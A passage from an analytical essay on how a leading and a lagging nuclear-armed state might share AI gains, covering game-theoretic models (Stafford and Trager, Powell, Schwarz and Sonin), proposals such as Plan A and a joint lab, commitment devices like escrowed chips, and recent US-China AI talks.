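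Money is simpler, but the two states would have to decide whether to fix the amount. At a 2 percent risk of war, the payment under Nash's formula rose from 1.3 to 14.8 as the leading state's wealth grew from 150 to 1,500. A payment fixed today would soon look far too small, and the lagging state might make a new demand. Shares in AI companies would partly solve this. A holding worth 1 percent of the leading state's wealth would grow from 1.5 to 15, staying close to the payments the formula gives without another crisis.

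But the leading state's laws would govern the shares. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank reserves despite its nuclear arsenal.

### When sharing works better than paying

Stafford and Trager's draft paper is the most detailed formal treatment of such a bargain. They ask when a leader would share some of its technology so that a laggard stays out of a dangerous race. The paper's title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs.

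In the model, two states build up knowledge of AI one discovery at a time, and the leader starts some number of discoveries ahead. In each period, either state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research might produce a discovery, but it might also cause an accident that hurts both states. Each advance at the frontier has the same chance of producing transformative AI, which ends the race. In every later period, the winner receives a benefit and the loser suffers a loss.

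An ordinary discovery is worth *α* per period to the leader if only the leader has it, and *α*/2 to each state if both have it. Sharing a discovery therefore transfers *α*/2 per period from the leader to the laggard. The joint benefit of a deal is that the laggard no longer pays for research that mostly repeats the leader's, and the two states suffer fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

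Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it passes on an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If the leader ever fails to share, or the laggard does any research, both permanently go back to racing. The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and it doesn't share that last discovery.

Both states must prefer a settlement to a race, so the size of the gap between them matters. A laggard close behind would rather compete because it has a good chance of winning, while a leader far ahead would rather keep its discoveries because it will almost certainly win anyway. Sometimes a deal is possible only when the gap is neither too small nor too large, which Stafford and Trager call the Goldilocks effect.

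In one example, an ordinary discovery is worth 0.9 per period, winning the race brings 1 per period, and losing gives a payoff of −4. The deal works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard races, and if it is three or more, the leader stops sharing.

In the example, the future is discounted at about 5 percent per period. Sharing one discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 per period, or about 9 in total. Losing the race instead of winning it lowers that payoff by 5 per period, or about 100 from the moment the race ends. The leader will therefore share while the laggard has a real chance of winning. When Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the total loss falls from about 100 to 40, and the leader won't share no matter how far behind the laggard is. Higher stakes can therefore make a deal easier to reach.

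Whether a deal is needed or possible also depends on the value of ordinary discoveries. If it is low, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up research even without a deal, so the leader may not need to share anything. If it is higher but accidents would do serious harm, the leader may share even with a distant laggard to stop it from experimenting. If it is too high, no deal works, whatever the gap between the two.

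Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail where sharing discoveries would succeed. Under a cash deal, the leader keeps all its discoveries, so the gap grows. As the laggard's chance of winning shrinks, the leader is willing to pay less. Eventually the laggard is so far behind that it wouldn't race even without payments, so the leader has no reason to pay. A laggard that foresees this will start racing just before that point, while it still has a chance. The leader expects that and stops paying a little earlier, which gives the laggard reason to break off earlier still. The same reasoning applies at every earlier point, so the two never make a deal. A single large payment doesn't help, because the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

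Sharing avoids the problem because the laggard never falls further behind, so it can always threaten to start racing again. In the model, sharing works and cash fails when ordinary discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is probably a long way off. In other cases only cash works. Renting out AI models would probably have the same weakness as cash, since the laggard would use the technology without learning how to make it.

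These deals can survive some secrecy. In one version of the model, the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing hidden research, but the laggard may still decide that cheating isn't worth the cost and the risk of an accident that exposes it. In another, the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader hands one over at regular intervals. That deal can collapse through bad luck if the leader has nothing new when a handover is due.

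### The nuclear treaty as a precedent

Stafford and Trager use the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology. Countries without the bomb objected to a permanent division between those that had it and those that didn't, and several of the objectors could have built one within a decade. The superpowers revised the draft, and the version the UN General Assembly approved in June 1968 promised civilian nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to acquire the bomb.

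Stafford and Trager cite the historian Dane Swango, who disputes that this is a trade. He argues that the United States had no commitment to provide such help when it ratified the treaty, and that it also shared nuclear technology with countries outside the treaty. Some studies find that civilian nuclear help makes countries more likely to seek weapons. Still, about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have done so.

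The countries that won these promises had no nuclear weapons. Like the latent nuclear states in Volpe's work, they had something to offer because they might build some. Stafford and Trager's laggard is in the same position with AI, since its only threat is to resume research. Their model leaves out war and sabotage.

A survivable deterrent would add a threat that doesn't fade as the AI gap grows. In principle, it could keep cash payments going long after the lagging state had lost any hope of catching up. But while the state could still threaten to resume research, that threat would probably give it much more leverage than the nuclear one, because it might be happy to resume research but not to risk a nuclear war.

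China is months behind in AI and could offer to restrain its AI development in exchange for a share of the gains, although nobody knows whether its gap falls in the model's middle range. Russia is barely in the race, so it has almost no such restraint to offer and would have to rely on its nuclear missiles.

### A joint laboratory

Goldstein and Salib propose that the United States and China merge two of their best AI companies, for example combining OpenAI and DeepSeek into "OpenSeek". Both governments would direct their AI spending to the merged company to give it the most compute and the best researchers in the world. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American version and a Chinese version. The two countries would divide inference compute, the computing power that runs finished models, roughly equally.

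The laboratory is meant to prevent cheating that simpler promises would allow. If each country only agreed to share its best model, it could secretly build a better one and share an inferior version. A country that uses the laboratory's products doesn't have to worry about this as long as the laboratory remains the best in the world. That condition is demanding because the United States would have to make sure that none of its other AI companies overtook OpenSeek, including companies that have far more compute today than DeepSeek.

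Goldstein and Salib say that sharing an AI model is effectively free because one country's use of software doesn't interfere with another's, but sharing also reduces the leader's advantage. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader gives up half the value of every discovery it shares, and a government that expected its lead to bring military dominance would expect to lose much more. Goldstein and Salib accept that the leader would give up its chance of dominance, but they think that chance isn't worth the risk of coming second or of a war along the way.

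Goldstein and Salib use nuclear weapons mainly as a comparison in their proposal. The United States and Russia could agree to limit missiles because the money saved can pay for schools and hospitals. Limiting AI would mean losing new medicines and economic growth, so Goldstein and Salib prefer sharing to disarmament. They also warn that a country falling behind might attack before its rival gained permanent military supremacy. That risk gives the leader a reason to share, but they do not explicitly give China's nuclear arsenal a part in setting the terms.

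### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes Plan A, under which an agreement between the United States and China would delay superintelligence until 2040. Other countries would join the agreement later. The same non-profit wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which a race between companies and countries ends badly.

China would benefit greatly from this arrangement. AI companies would publish how they train their models and share "everything but the model weights", Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026). Chinese companies could then catch up. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips and inspect each other's data centres. They would also cap AI capabilities and raise the cap for both countries at the same time.

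In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped with some of the writing, gives the group's two reasons for thinking China would accept. Chinese leaders share American worries about social disruption and loss of control, and an enforced tie would be better for China than a race it is currently losing.

Plan A also deals with unequal growth. Alexander calculates that if the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, and the United States could easily crush China. The plan would therefore confine the fastest AI-driven growth to zones that all parties can monitor. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes a scenario that caps each country's growth at one doubling a year through tradable limits on compute.

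The fear of being crushed by a richer rival seems exaggerated for a state with a working deterrent. The United States is already far richer than Russia and hasn't crushed it. The size of the rival's economy would be less dangerous than what it could build, such as sensors and interceptors that might disarm the weaker state.

Other countries would get data centres on their territory, access to the models, and part of the wealth that AI creates. In return, they would follow rules they had little say in making. Alexander calls this "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI. Russia would be among these countries. Under Plan A, a country's influence depends on its chips and AI companies, and hardly at all on its warheads.

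Under the plan, each side could destroy the other's newest data centres if the deal broke down, either through remote kill switches or because the data centres were in third countries. Either side could then stop the other from racing without starting a world war. The scenario ends with governments giving trustworthy AI systems a veto over nuclear launches, but nobody in it obtains a share of AI by threatening to use a nuclear weapon.

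Some proposed agreements wouldn't narrow the gap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances while keeping today's safe AI applications available. This would keep a lagging state from falling much further behind, but the leader wouldn't have to share its research.

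### A deal offered from strength

In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner proposed that the United States and its allies first build a clear lead in developing superintelligence. Once it was obvious that they would win, they would offer China and other rivals the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, those states would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety rules.

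Aschenbrenner expects a lead of even a few years to be militarily decisive, including against nuclear deterrents. If so, a lagging state would gain little from its missiles in the final deal. The missiles matter more before the lead becomes decisive, because the deal is offered partly to stop a losing state from making a last desperate attempt at sabotage or war.

In Stafford and Trager's model, however, a leader that is sure to win usually has the least reason to share. Aschenbrenner's offer would come at that point, so the lagging state would depend on the leader's generosity or continuing fear of a war. If superintelligence had also made the lagging state's missiles useless, it could depend only on the leader's generosity.

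Goldstein and Salib aren't sure that advanced AI would defeat nuclear deterrents. If it did, they write in a companion commentary for LawAI, the leader would soon be the only nuclear power and might demand tribute from everyone else, including lagging states that had hoped to receive payments. A deterrent that still worked would give a lagging state a reason to expect the leader to keep its promises, which Aschenbrenner's offer otherwise lacks.

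### Would the leading state agree?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms that would attract China to Plan A are the ones Washington would find hardest to accept. China would get American algorithms, time to catch up, and a place near the frontier. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Inspections can show whether each side is complying, but they can't make the terms acceptable to either side.

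Friedman also doubts that China would want what Plan A offers. Its leaders might fully understand the dangers of AI and still prefer weaker systems under their own control to better ones that came with foreign inspectors. The small number of H200 orders is some evidence for this, although opening data centres to inspectors is a much bigger step than buying chips.

Plan A doesn't claim that governments are likely to adopt it. Its authors put the chance of something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours. Friedman gives their individual estimates as 3 to 15 percent and adds that they see a 48 percent chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo responded in the Axios interview that it is worth recommending what would actually be good, even to an audience that probably won't listen.

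A stronger reply is that the leading state would also make itself safer by settling. Kokotajlo thinks people are more likely than not to lose control of AI if the race continues, and puts the chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at about 15 percent. Suppose the leading state has wealth of 150, of which 50 comes from AI, and values its survival at 1,000. Giving up half the AI gains would cost it 25. The settlement would be worth that if it lowered the chance of losing everything by more than about 2 percentage points, and Kokotajlo's estimates imply a reduction of at least 35 points.

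So a president who shared Kokotajlo's fears would think Plan A a small sacrifice, while one who put the danger of racing at 1 percent would reject it. But even an American government that agreed about the danger might dispute the terms and hold out for a slowdown that kept the United States ahead.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. Since Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. Washington might accept this plan more easily because it doesn't begin with a gift to China.

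Friedman would start with smaller steps: crisis hotlines, shared tests for dangerous capabilities, limited access to declared civilian data centres, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, and some relief from export controls in return for good behaviour. Of these, only the export relief would give a lagging state a substantial share of AI gains.

### What the two governments have discussed

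The United States and China have started on several items like these, but not on the last one. AI became a regular subject of their summits in 2026. Before President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the main topics were the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property (Asia Times, 2026), which is close to the opposite of sharing it.

At that summit, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of superintelligence, their agreed term for advanced AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. The word "benefits" leaves room for a discussion of sharing, but the public announcement did not mention it. Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super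 intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

The next exchange was due at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said beforehand that the US and China would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a modest kind of technology sharing. In Stafford and Trager's model, a leader can also pass on ways of operating AI safely, and it has good reason to do so because an accident abroad could hurt it too.

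China's ambassador, Xie Feng, spoke at the same New York dinner and called for wider cooperation in trade, science and technology, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix News (凤凰网, 2026). Trump had taken a narrower position in September, when he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

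The outcomes of the Shenzhen meeting mostly concerned military safety. Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent described as one of the trip's main achievements. He gave no details about AI access or technology transfer, and said American laboratories needed to keep their lead. The incident channel also remained vague. Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was unclear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

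The United States was moving away from sharing chips. It announced its new rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies three days before the leaders met. The two governments have discussed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country, but only on goods that neither considers strategic.

As far as the public record shows, neither government has proposed sharing the gains from AI. China can buy second-tier chips, and the two sides may exchange testing methods, but nobody has announced talks on dividing compute, sharing algorithms or paying China part of the proceeds. Neither government has publicly offered nuclear restraint in exchange for AI either. The agreement on military decisions comes closest to linking AI and nuclear weapons, but it applies equally to both countries and gives China no technology in return.

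## Would either side keep the bargain?

No court can make a nuclear-armed state honour a settlement. The leading state might stop sharing once it no longer feared its rival, and the lagging state might take its share and then ask for more. A government that expects the other side to cheat later may refuse to sign, even if the terms would suit both countries.

### When the leading state outgrows its promise

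A rival should believe a rising state's promises only if that state would still want to keep them once it is stronger. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how to calculate how much the rising state can credibly promise.

To apply the method to AI, suppose the gains are worth 1 every year and both states value next year's gains at 0.9 times this year's, so all the gains together are worth 10. Suppose also that the lagging state could secure 60 percent of them permanently by acting now, perhaps through sabotage. That share is worth 6, so the lagging state should reject any settlement worth less.

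The leading state can give the lagging state all of this year's gains, which are worth 1. It can also promise a share of later gains, but by next year it will be stronger and won't accept less than it could then take by force. If it could take 95 percent, the lagging state can count on only the other 5 percent, worth 0.5 from next year on. The best believable offer is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45, far below 6, so the lagging state acts now and the resulting conflict harms both countries.

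If the lagging state's position would fall only to 58 percent, the best offer is worth 1 + 0.9 × 5.8 = 6.22, and a deal is possible. The leader could, for example, hand over 78 percent of this year's gains and 58 percent of each later year's.

A deal remains possible here as long as the lagging state's position doesn't fall below about 56 percent. The margin is thin because the leader can give away only one year's gains before it becomes stronger. Faster growth makes it thinner. If the gains doubled to 2 a year from next year on, a deal would become impossible after a fall of about 2 percentage points instead of about 4.

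Powell finds that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two states would save by not fighting. Both states would like the rising one to guarantee its future behaviour, but, as *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* (Political Violence at a Glance) argues, both know that the guarantee would become worthless once that state was dominant.

A few years of good behaviour also wouldn't prove that the leading state meant to keep the bargain. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that in the standard models a rising state wants peace so that it can keep growing. A leading state that planned to stop paying in ten years would therefore pay on time until then.

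### Sabotage, seizure and nuclear war

Powell's calculation assumes that the lagging state can secure something lasting by acting now, but nuclear war can't do that. If war would leave both states with nothing, acting now is worth 0, and the lagging state should accept any offer, including one worth 1.45. The leader's inability to promise more then gives the lagging state no reason to start a war. But the lagging state also has little to bargain with, unless it can use brinkmanship to make it dangerous for the leader to refuse.

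Sabotage and seizure fit the calculation better. A state that wrecked its rival's data centres, or took over the factories supplying them, might keep the two countries closer together for years while its nuclear weapons limited the reply. Sabotage is unlikely to secure 60 percent for ever, but a delay might be enough. If it secured 60 percent for two years and the lagging state then fell to 5 percent, it would be worth about 1.55, slightly more than the leader's best offer. A one-year delay would be worth only 1.05. (Both figures leave out the risk that sabotage leads to war.)

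Protecting data centres could therefore make a settlement easier to reach. If sabotage could secure only a permanent 10 percent, acting now would be worth 1, and the offer of 1.45 would be enough. Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 430*, reports that RAND researchers recommend dispersed, hardened data centres with spare capacity. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience ahead of winning the race or slowing it down.

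The advice Clark reports comes from a study of preventive attack, in which a state uses force to stop a rival from overtaking it or to protect its own lead. In the working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Burdette and Demelash examine three scenarios and judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

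According to Clark, the study names four factors in a decision to attack: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders expect conflict even if they don't attack. That conflict could be a war, or a rival using its new strength to make excessive demands. A settlement could help by slowing the shift in power and making later demands seem less likely. The danger is greatest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and lasting, decisive military advantages. Clark warns that telling leaders how powerful AI could become might make an attack more likely. But the same belief would also give them more reason to settle, if they could find a credible promise.

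### Binding the leading state

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They see two main difficulties. AI could make a country so powerful that penalties that look severe today become trivial. The people in charge may also be replaced, or may change their minds once they could achieve dominance.

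A government can bind itself by making a promise damaging to break, usually by giving its word in public. In Patell and Guest's model, this restrains an aggressive government only if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking the promise. Damage to its reputation is rarely that severe. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and they would probably be even more forgiving if the adversary had used a nuclear threat to get it. A dominant state also has less reason to care what other governments think.

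Patell and Guest suggest several ways to strengthen such a promise. The United States could require the president to consult Congress before a first strike, appoint officials with a record of restraint, and write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave. They think each measure alone would probably not be enough, but several together might reassure a rival.

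Making a sacrifice up front works less well. A government that secretly hoped to gain 100 from domination would scrap weapons worth 10 if this prevented an attack in the meantime. A peaceful government might scrap them too, so a rival can't tell from this which kind of government it faces. Yearly sacrifices have the same weakness if the government must make them whether or not it keeps its promise.

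Domestic politics can also defeat a settlement that benefits the country as a whole. In one of Powell's models, a governing faction goes to war because victory improves its chance of staying in power. Refusing to pay could also help a government stay in power. Suppose a leading state has wealth of 150, would lose all of it in a war, and is asked to pay 10. If only wealth matters, it should pay when refusing carries more than a 6.7 percent risk of war. But suppose its government cares about that wealth only while in office, and expects an 80 percent chance of staying there if it refuses and 70 percent if it pays. It would then accept a risk of up to about 18 percent. A new government elected on a promise to end the payments might accept an even higher risk.

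### Chips held abroad

Under an escrow arrangement, the leading state would deposit something valuable with a third party and lose the deposit if it broke the agreement. If the deposit were money, the leader could wait to get it back and then cheat. Patell and Guest think chips would work better, because the United States could leave them abroad indefinitely and still use them remotely. The host country could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word.

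The deposit would have to be very large. If the United States kept 10 of its 74 units of compute abroad, it would risk nearly 14 percent of its stock. Once the stock had grown tenfold, those chips would be obsolete and make up little more than 1 percent of it, so the agreement would need to require depositing a fixed proportion of all new chips. Patell and Guest also mention depositing prized historical artefacts, because AI wouldn't make those more plentiful. A dominant state might still take its deposit back by force, so the host would have to be ready to destroy it at once.

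Escrow seems better suited to a promise to pay than to a promise not to conquer. At a 4 percent discount rate, a leader that stops paying 1 a year gains about 25 in present value, so the loss of a deposit worth 30 would make stopping unprofitable. That deposit is a fifth of the leader's wealth in the running example, but if it consisted of chips held abroad, the leader could keep using them. No realistic deposit would match the value of dominating every rival. But as long as the lagging state's missiles still protected it from conquest, the chips in a settlement would only have to secure the payments.

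### Making a breach impossible or automatic

Patell and Guest use the term "foreclosure guarantee" for a step that would make it very difficult or impossible for the leader to destroy its rivals. For example, the leader could build only AI systems that refuse to design weapons capable of doing so. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to be sure that no secret model lacked the restriction, that peaceful inventions had no military use, and that each generation of AI would pass the restriction on to the next. A rule that nobody could remove would also make mistakes harder to correct.

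Weapons could have built-in limits. Patell and Guest discuss systems that fire only after an enemy attacks, but a government might trigger its own weapons by faking an attack. A missile that disables itself inside a particular country's airspace would be simpler, since it only has to detect its own location. Such a missile would reassure that country only if the leader had few other weapons that could do the same job.

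Automatic penalties have a precedent in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Any participant could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An ally of the offender couldn't use its veto to stop this, because a veto would only block the vote to keep sanctions lifted. A settlement on AI could work similarly by shutting down certain data centres unless each government regularly confirmed that the other was complying. But either government could then shut them down by making a false accusation.

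None of these measures would be enough for a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it. Patell and Guest think real governments will be less sure. A rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States would get it, or that the United States would use it for conquest. If it gave each of these a one-in-two chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, it would see a one-in-eight chance of conquest. Measures that halved only the last probability would lower the chance of conquest to one in 16, which might be enough to prevent a desperate attack.

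### Proving compliance

A leader that keeps the bargain still has to prove it to the lagging state. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI chips with an extra processor that could let others verify what the chip has done and what it will do. In a settlement, the two states might use such chips to check that the lagging state was getting the computing power it had been promised, or that neither state was training a forbidden model. Patell and Guest report that the technology might take several years to develop.

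Each government would worry that the other had hidden a weakness in the design. Aarne and Petrie cite suspicions that the American National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. To address this worry, each side could design and make its own processor, and every chip would carry both and lock if the two processors disagreed. Neither side would then have to trust the other's processor, but both would still have to trust the casing that protects the mechanism comparing them. Aarne and Petrie hope that, with this duplication, the security features would add only 10 percent to a chip's price, up from about 5 percent.

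Someone could also tamper with the chips at the factory. If inspectors took apart one finished device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips, and an over 99 percent chance if 5,000 were altered. Random checks are therefore good at catching a government running a large secret project, but much worse at preventing theft, since Aarne and Petrie warn that a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model. Governments would also need to register ordinary chips and look for hidden stockpiles of them.

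Human inspectors would create a different problem, because they could expose each side's secrets. In Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so closely mixed, and often so alike, that checking an agreement would mean intruding on a country's military and economic secrets. To confirm that the leader was sharing its best model, inspectors might have to see how it trained every other model. They would also learn the layout of its data centres, which would help a saboteur. Inspectors who checked the lagging state's missiles might help the leader find them.

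Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that requires military AI to look different from civilian AI, for example by running on distinct hardware. This could make limits on military use easier to check, but it wouldn't show whether the leader was sharing its gains fairly. The simplest settlements, transfers of money or chips, need the least inspection because the receiving government can count what arrives.

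### Does handing over technology solve the problem?

The leading state can't take back know-how once it has shared it, so the lagging state doesn't have to trust it on past transfers. In the earlier example, a transfer that kept the lagging state's position at 58 percent, instead of letting it fall to 5 percent, would raise the leader's best believable offer from 1.45 to 6.22. The transfer slows the shift in power, which makes the leader's other promises easier to believe, so it can work even if the technology brings in little income.

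A transfer can also leave the leading state facing a stronger rival. Powell discusses a model by Fearon in which each concession strengthens the recipient and so leads to another demand. If the recipient's strength grows smoothly, the conceding state makes a series of small concessions, each just tolerable enough to accept, and the two states never fight. But a transfer that suddenly made the recipient much stronger could lead to war. Powell's example is a mountain pass that gives whoever holds it a military advantage. In AI, the equivalent might be a complete set of chipmaking equipment, or a model that can carry out AI research by itself.

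Powell calculates that if war destroys a fraction *d* of what is in dispute, the recipient's chance of winning must rise by at least *d*/(1 − *d*) to make fighting certain. That is 11 percentage points if war would destroy a tenth, and 100 points if it would destroy half. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half, so fear of a large transfer probably wouldn't make the leading state attack, but it could easily make that state refuse the transfer.

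The leader may be especially reluctant if it alone has AGI. Burdette and Demelash think a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. A settlement that included the technology would require the leader to give away something it might otherwise be tempted to defend by force.

Transfers don't remove the need for trust either, because training methods go out of date. A lagging state that received everything the leader knew in 2027 could be far behind again by 2030, and would then depend on the leader's promise to share newer methods. Stafford and Trager's schedule, in which the leader hands over an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, avoids both a sudden jump and a widening gap, but it works only if the leader would not gain by stopping.

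### Why would the lagging state stop asking?

The leading state also has reason for distrust, because the lagging state would still have its missiles after receiving its share and could use them to back another demand.

Paying in instalments gives the recipient a reason to keep the bargain. A recipient that has collected a lump sum has nothing to lose by making new threats. Schwarz and Sonin show that a continuous stream of payments can keep the peace because the recipient would lose future payments if it made new threats. They mention medieval cities that paid stronger neighbours every year, and the Mongols, who collected modest but regular tribute with relatively small forces. They allow one exception for lump sums, based on a legend that the people of Rome gave Attila the Hun all their gold, which left him with less reason to conquer the city.

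Payments that strengthen the recipient need not grow for ever. In one of Schwarz and Sonin's examples, a war would bring the aggressor 1 unit a year if it had been receiving nothing, and close to 2 if it had been receiving a great deal. The payments needed to keep the peace rise and level off at about 1.62 units a year. In another example, each extra unit paid adds a full unit to what the aggressor could win. The payments must then keep growing, and a victim that fears heavy losses does better to fight at once. A leader could therefore keep paying for much longer in forms that add little to what its rival could win in a war, such as consumer goods or medicines, than in military technology.

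Those examples assume that the aggressor would profit from a war. A lagging nuclear state would not, so it would have to rely on brinkmanship, which makes a settlement less peaceful. In some versions of Schwarz and Sonin's model, the aggressor must occasionally do something dangerous even when the victim has made the expected concessions. Otherwise, the victim would conclude that the aggressor had lost its nerve and would stop making concessions for good. Schwarz and Sonin see a similar pattern in Northern Ireland, where the Irish Republican Army carried out occasional attacks while Britain made slow concessions. If a lagging state provoked a crisis every five years and each crisis had a 1 percent chance of becoming a nuclear war, the total risk over 50 years would be nearly 10 percent. The model also allows for concessions without provocations, but it does not guarantee that the two governments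 would reach that outcome.

Every new demand also changes what the leading state believes about its rival. Powell describes how Britain and France made larger and larger concessions to Germany in the 1930s to find out what would satisfy Hitler. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, the British government became increasingly confident that nothing it was willing to give would be enough, and chose to fight. A lagging state that asked for more soon after receiving its first payment could convince the leader that no settlement would last.

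Better ways of making promises could add to the problem. Patell and Guest warn that adversaries might find it easier to coerce the United States into particular commitments if it could bind itself. A government that can't bind itself to 20 years of payments can give that as a reason for refusing to promise them.

### Refusing the first claimant

Other nuclear-armed states would be watching. Economists study this problem with the example of a chain of shops that has branches in 20 towns and may face a new competitor in each town in turn. Starting a price war in the first town costs the chain more than sharing the customers there, but it might scare off the competitors in the other 19.

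The economist Reinhard Selten pointed out a flaw in this plan. In the last town, the chain has nobody left to scare, so it will share the market. Everyone can foresee this, so a price war in the 19th town would scare nobody either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first town. Game theorists later showed that if competitors see even a small chance that the chain would start price wars regardless of the cost, the chain can benefit from fighting early to encourage that belief.

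A leading state could refuse the first nuclear claimant for the same reason. In the earlier example, its critical risk rose from 0.87 to 2.6 percent when it expected two further demands for 10, but that assumes one refusal would deter both. If a refusal had only a one-in-four chance of doing so, the expected saving would fall from 30 to 15 and the critical risk to 1.3 percent. A company can also survive many price wars, whereas a government that tried to build a reputation through nuclear crises might not survive the first few.

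The leader could instead choose terms that other states can't easily copy. A payment to China for limiting its AI research would give North Korea no basis for a claim, because North Korea has no comparable research to limit. Openly paying a country because it has missiles would set a much broader precedent. Governments have also tried to hide awkward concessions, as Kennedy did with the missiles in Turkey and Russia did with Ukraine's debts. A settlement that moved large amounts of money or thousands of chips every year would be difficult to keep secret.

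### Countries without nuclear weapons

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that agree not to acquire nuclear weapons are promised help with civilian nuclear technology. A settlement that rewarded only nuclear-armed states would instead give other countries a reason to build a bomb, because they could then qualify.

The reward could be enormous for a poor country. The American and South Korean economies together are about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, so a yearly payment of a tenth of a percent of their output would double North Korea's income. Other governments would notice, but a new nuclear state would need many years to build a deterrent that could survive a first strike, and would probably face sanctions or even an attack along the way. By the time it was ready to make a claim, the leading state might have stopped paying.

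The leader could remove the temptation to build nuclear weapons by treating countries without them at least as well as countries that have them. Doing this with cash would be expensive. Roughly 31 countries could build nuclear weapons but haven't. If each received 1.3, the payment that Nash's formula gives for a 2 percent risk of war, the total would be about 40, more than a quarter of the leader's wealth. Offering access to AI models would be much cheaper, because the leader could sell it at a low price and still cover its costs.

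The lagging state might support such an offer, since each new nuclear power would compete with it for the leader's money. Shared dangers could also bring the two sides together. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of game models published by RAND, Root (2026) adds risks such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation to the AGI race and concludes that they could create conditions for cooperation.

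### Terms that could hold

A settlement is self-enforcing if, in every year, each government would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Suppose the leading state pays 1 a year, and the lagging state would answer a missed payment with pressure that carries a 0.1 percent yearly risk of war. If the leader values its survival at 1,000, as before, its expected loss from that risk is 1.15 a year, so it keeps paying. If new defences cut its expected losses in a war by a fifth, that figure would fall to 0.92 and it would stop paying.

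The lagging state must also be willing to apply the pressure. It would lose 1.02 from one year of pressure, which is worthwhile if that restores payments worth 25 in total. If the pressure were unlikely to work, or would take decades, the leader could safely ignore the threat.

The lagging state must also prefer its existing share to the chance of a larger one. Suppose it receives 1 a year and asks for 2, and the leader might respond by ending all payments. The lagging state could gain 1 a year or lose 1 a year, so it should ask only if it thinks the leader is more likely than not to agree. If the settlement also included trade worth 3 a year to the lagging state, and the leader would end that as well, the chance of success would have to be above 80 percent. However, the leader's threat to end the trade would be hard to believe if the leader had come to depend on it.

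| Form of sharing | What the leading state loses by stopping | What the lagging state loses if a new demand ends the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | Relief from pressure | Later payments |
| Paid access to models | Relief from pressure, and revenue | Services that its economy relies on |
| Chips in a third country that both states use | Relief from pressure, and its own use of the chips | Its share of the computing power |
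| A steady flow of training methods | Relief from pressure | Newer methods, but not the ones it has |
| Shares in AI companies | Relief from pressure, and some foreign investors' trust | The shares, if the leader freezes them |

A large holding of shares would also give a lagging state a financial reason not to attack the leader's data centres, because an attack or a war would make the shares worth much less.

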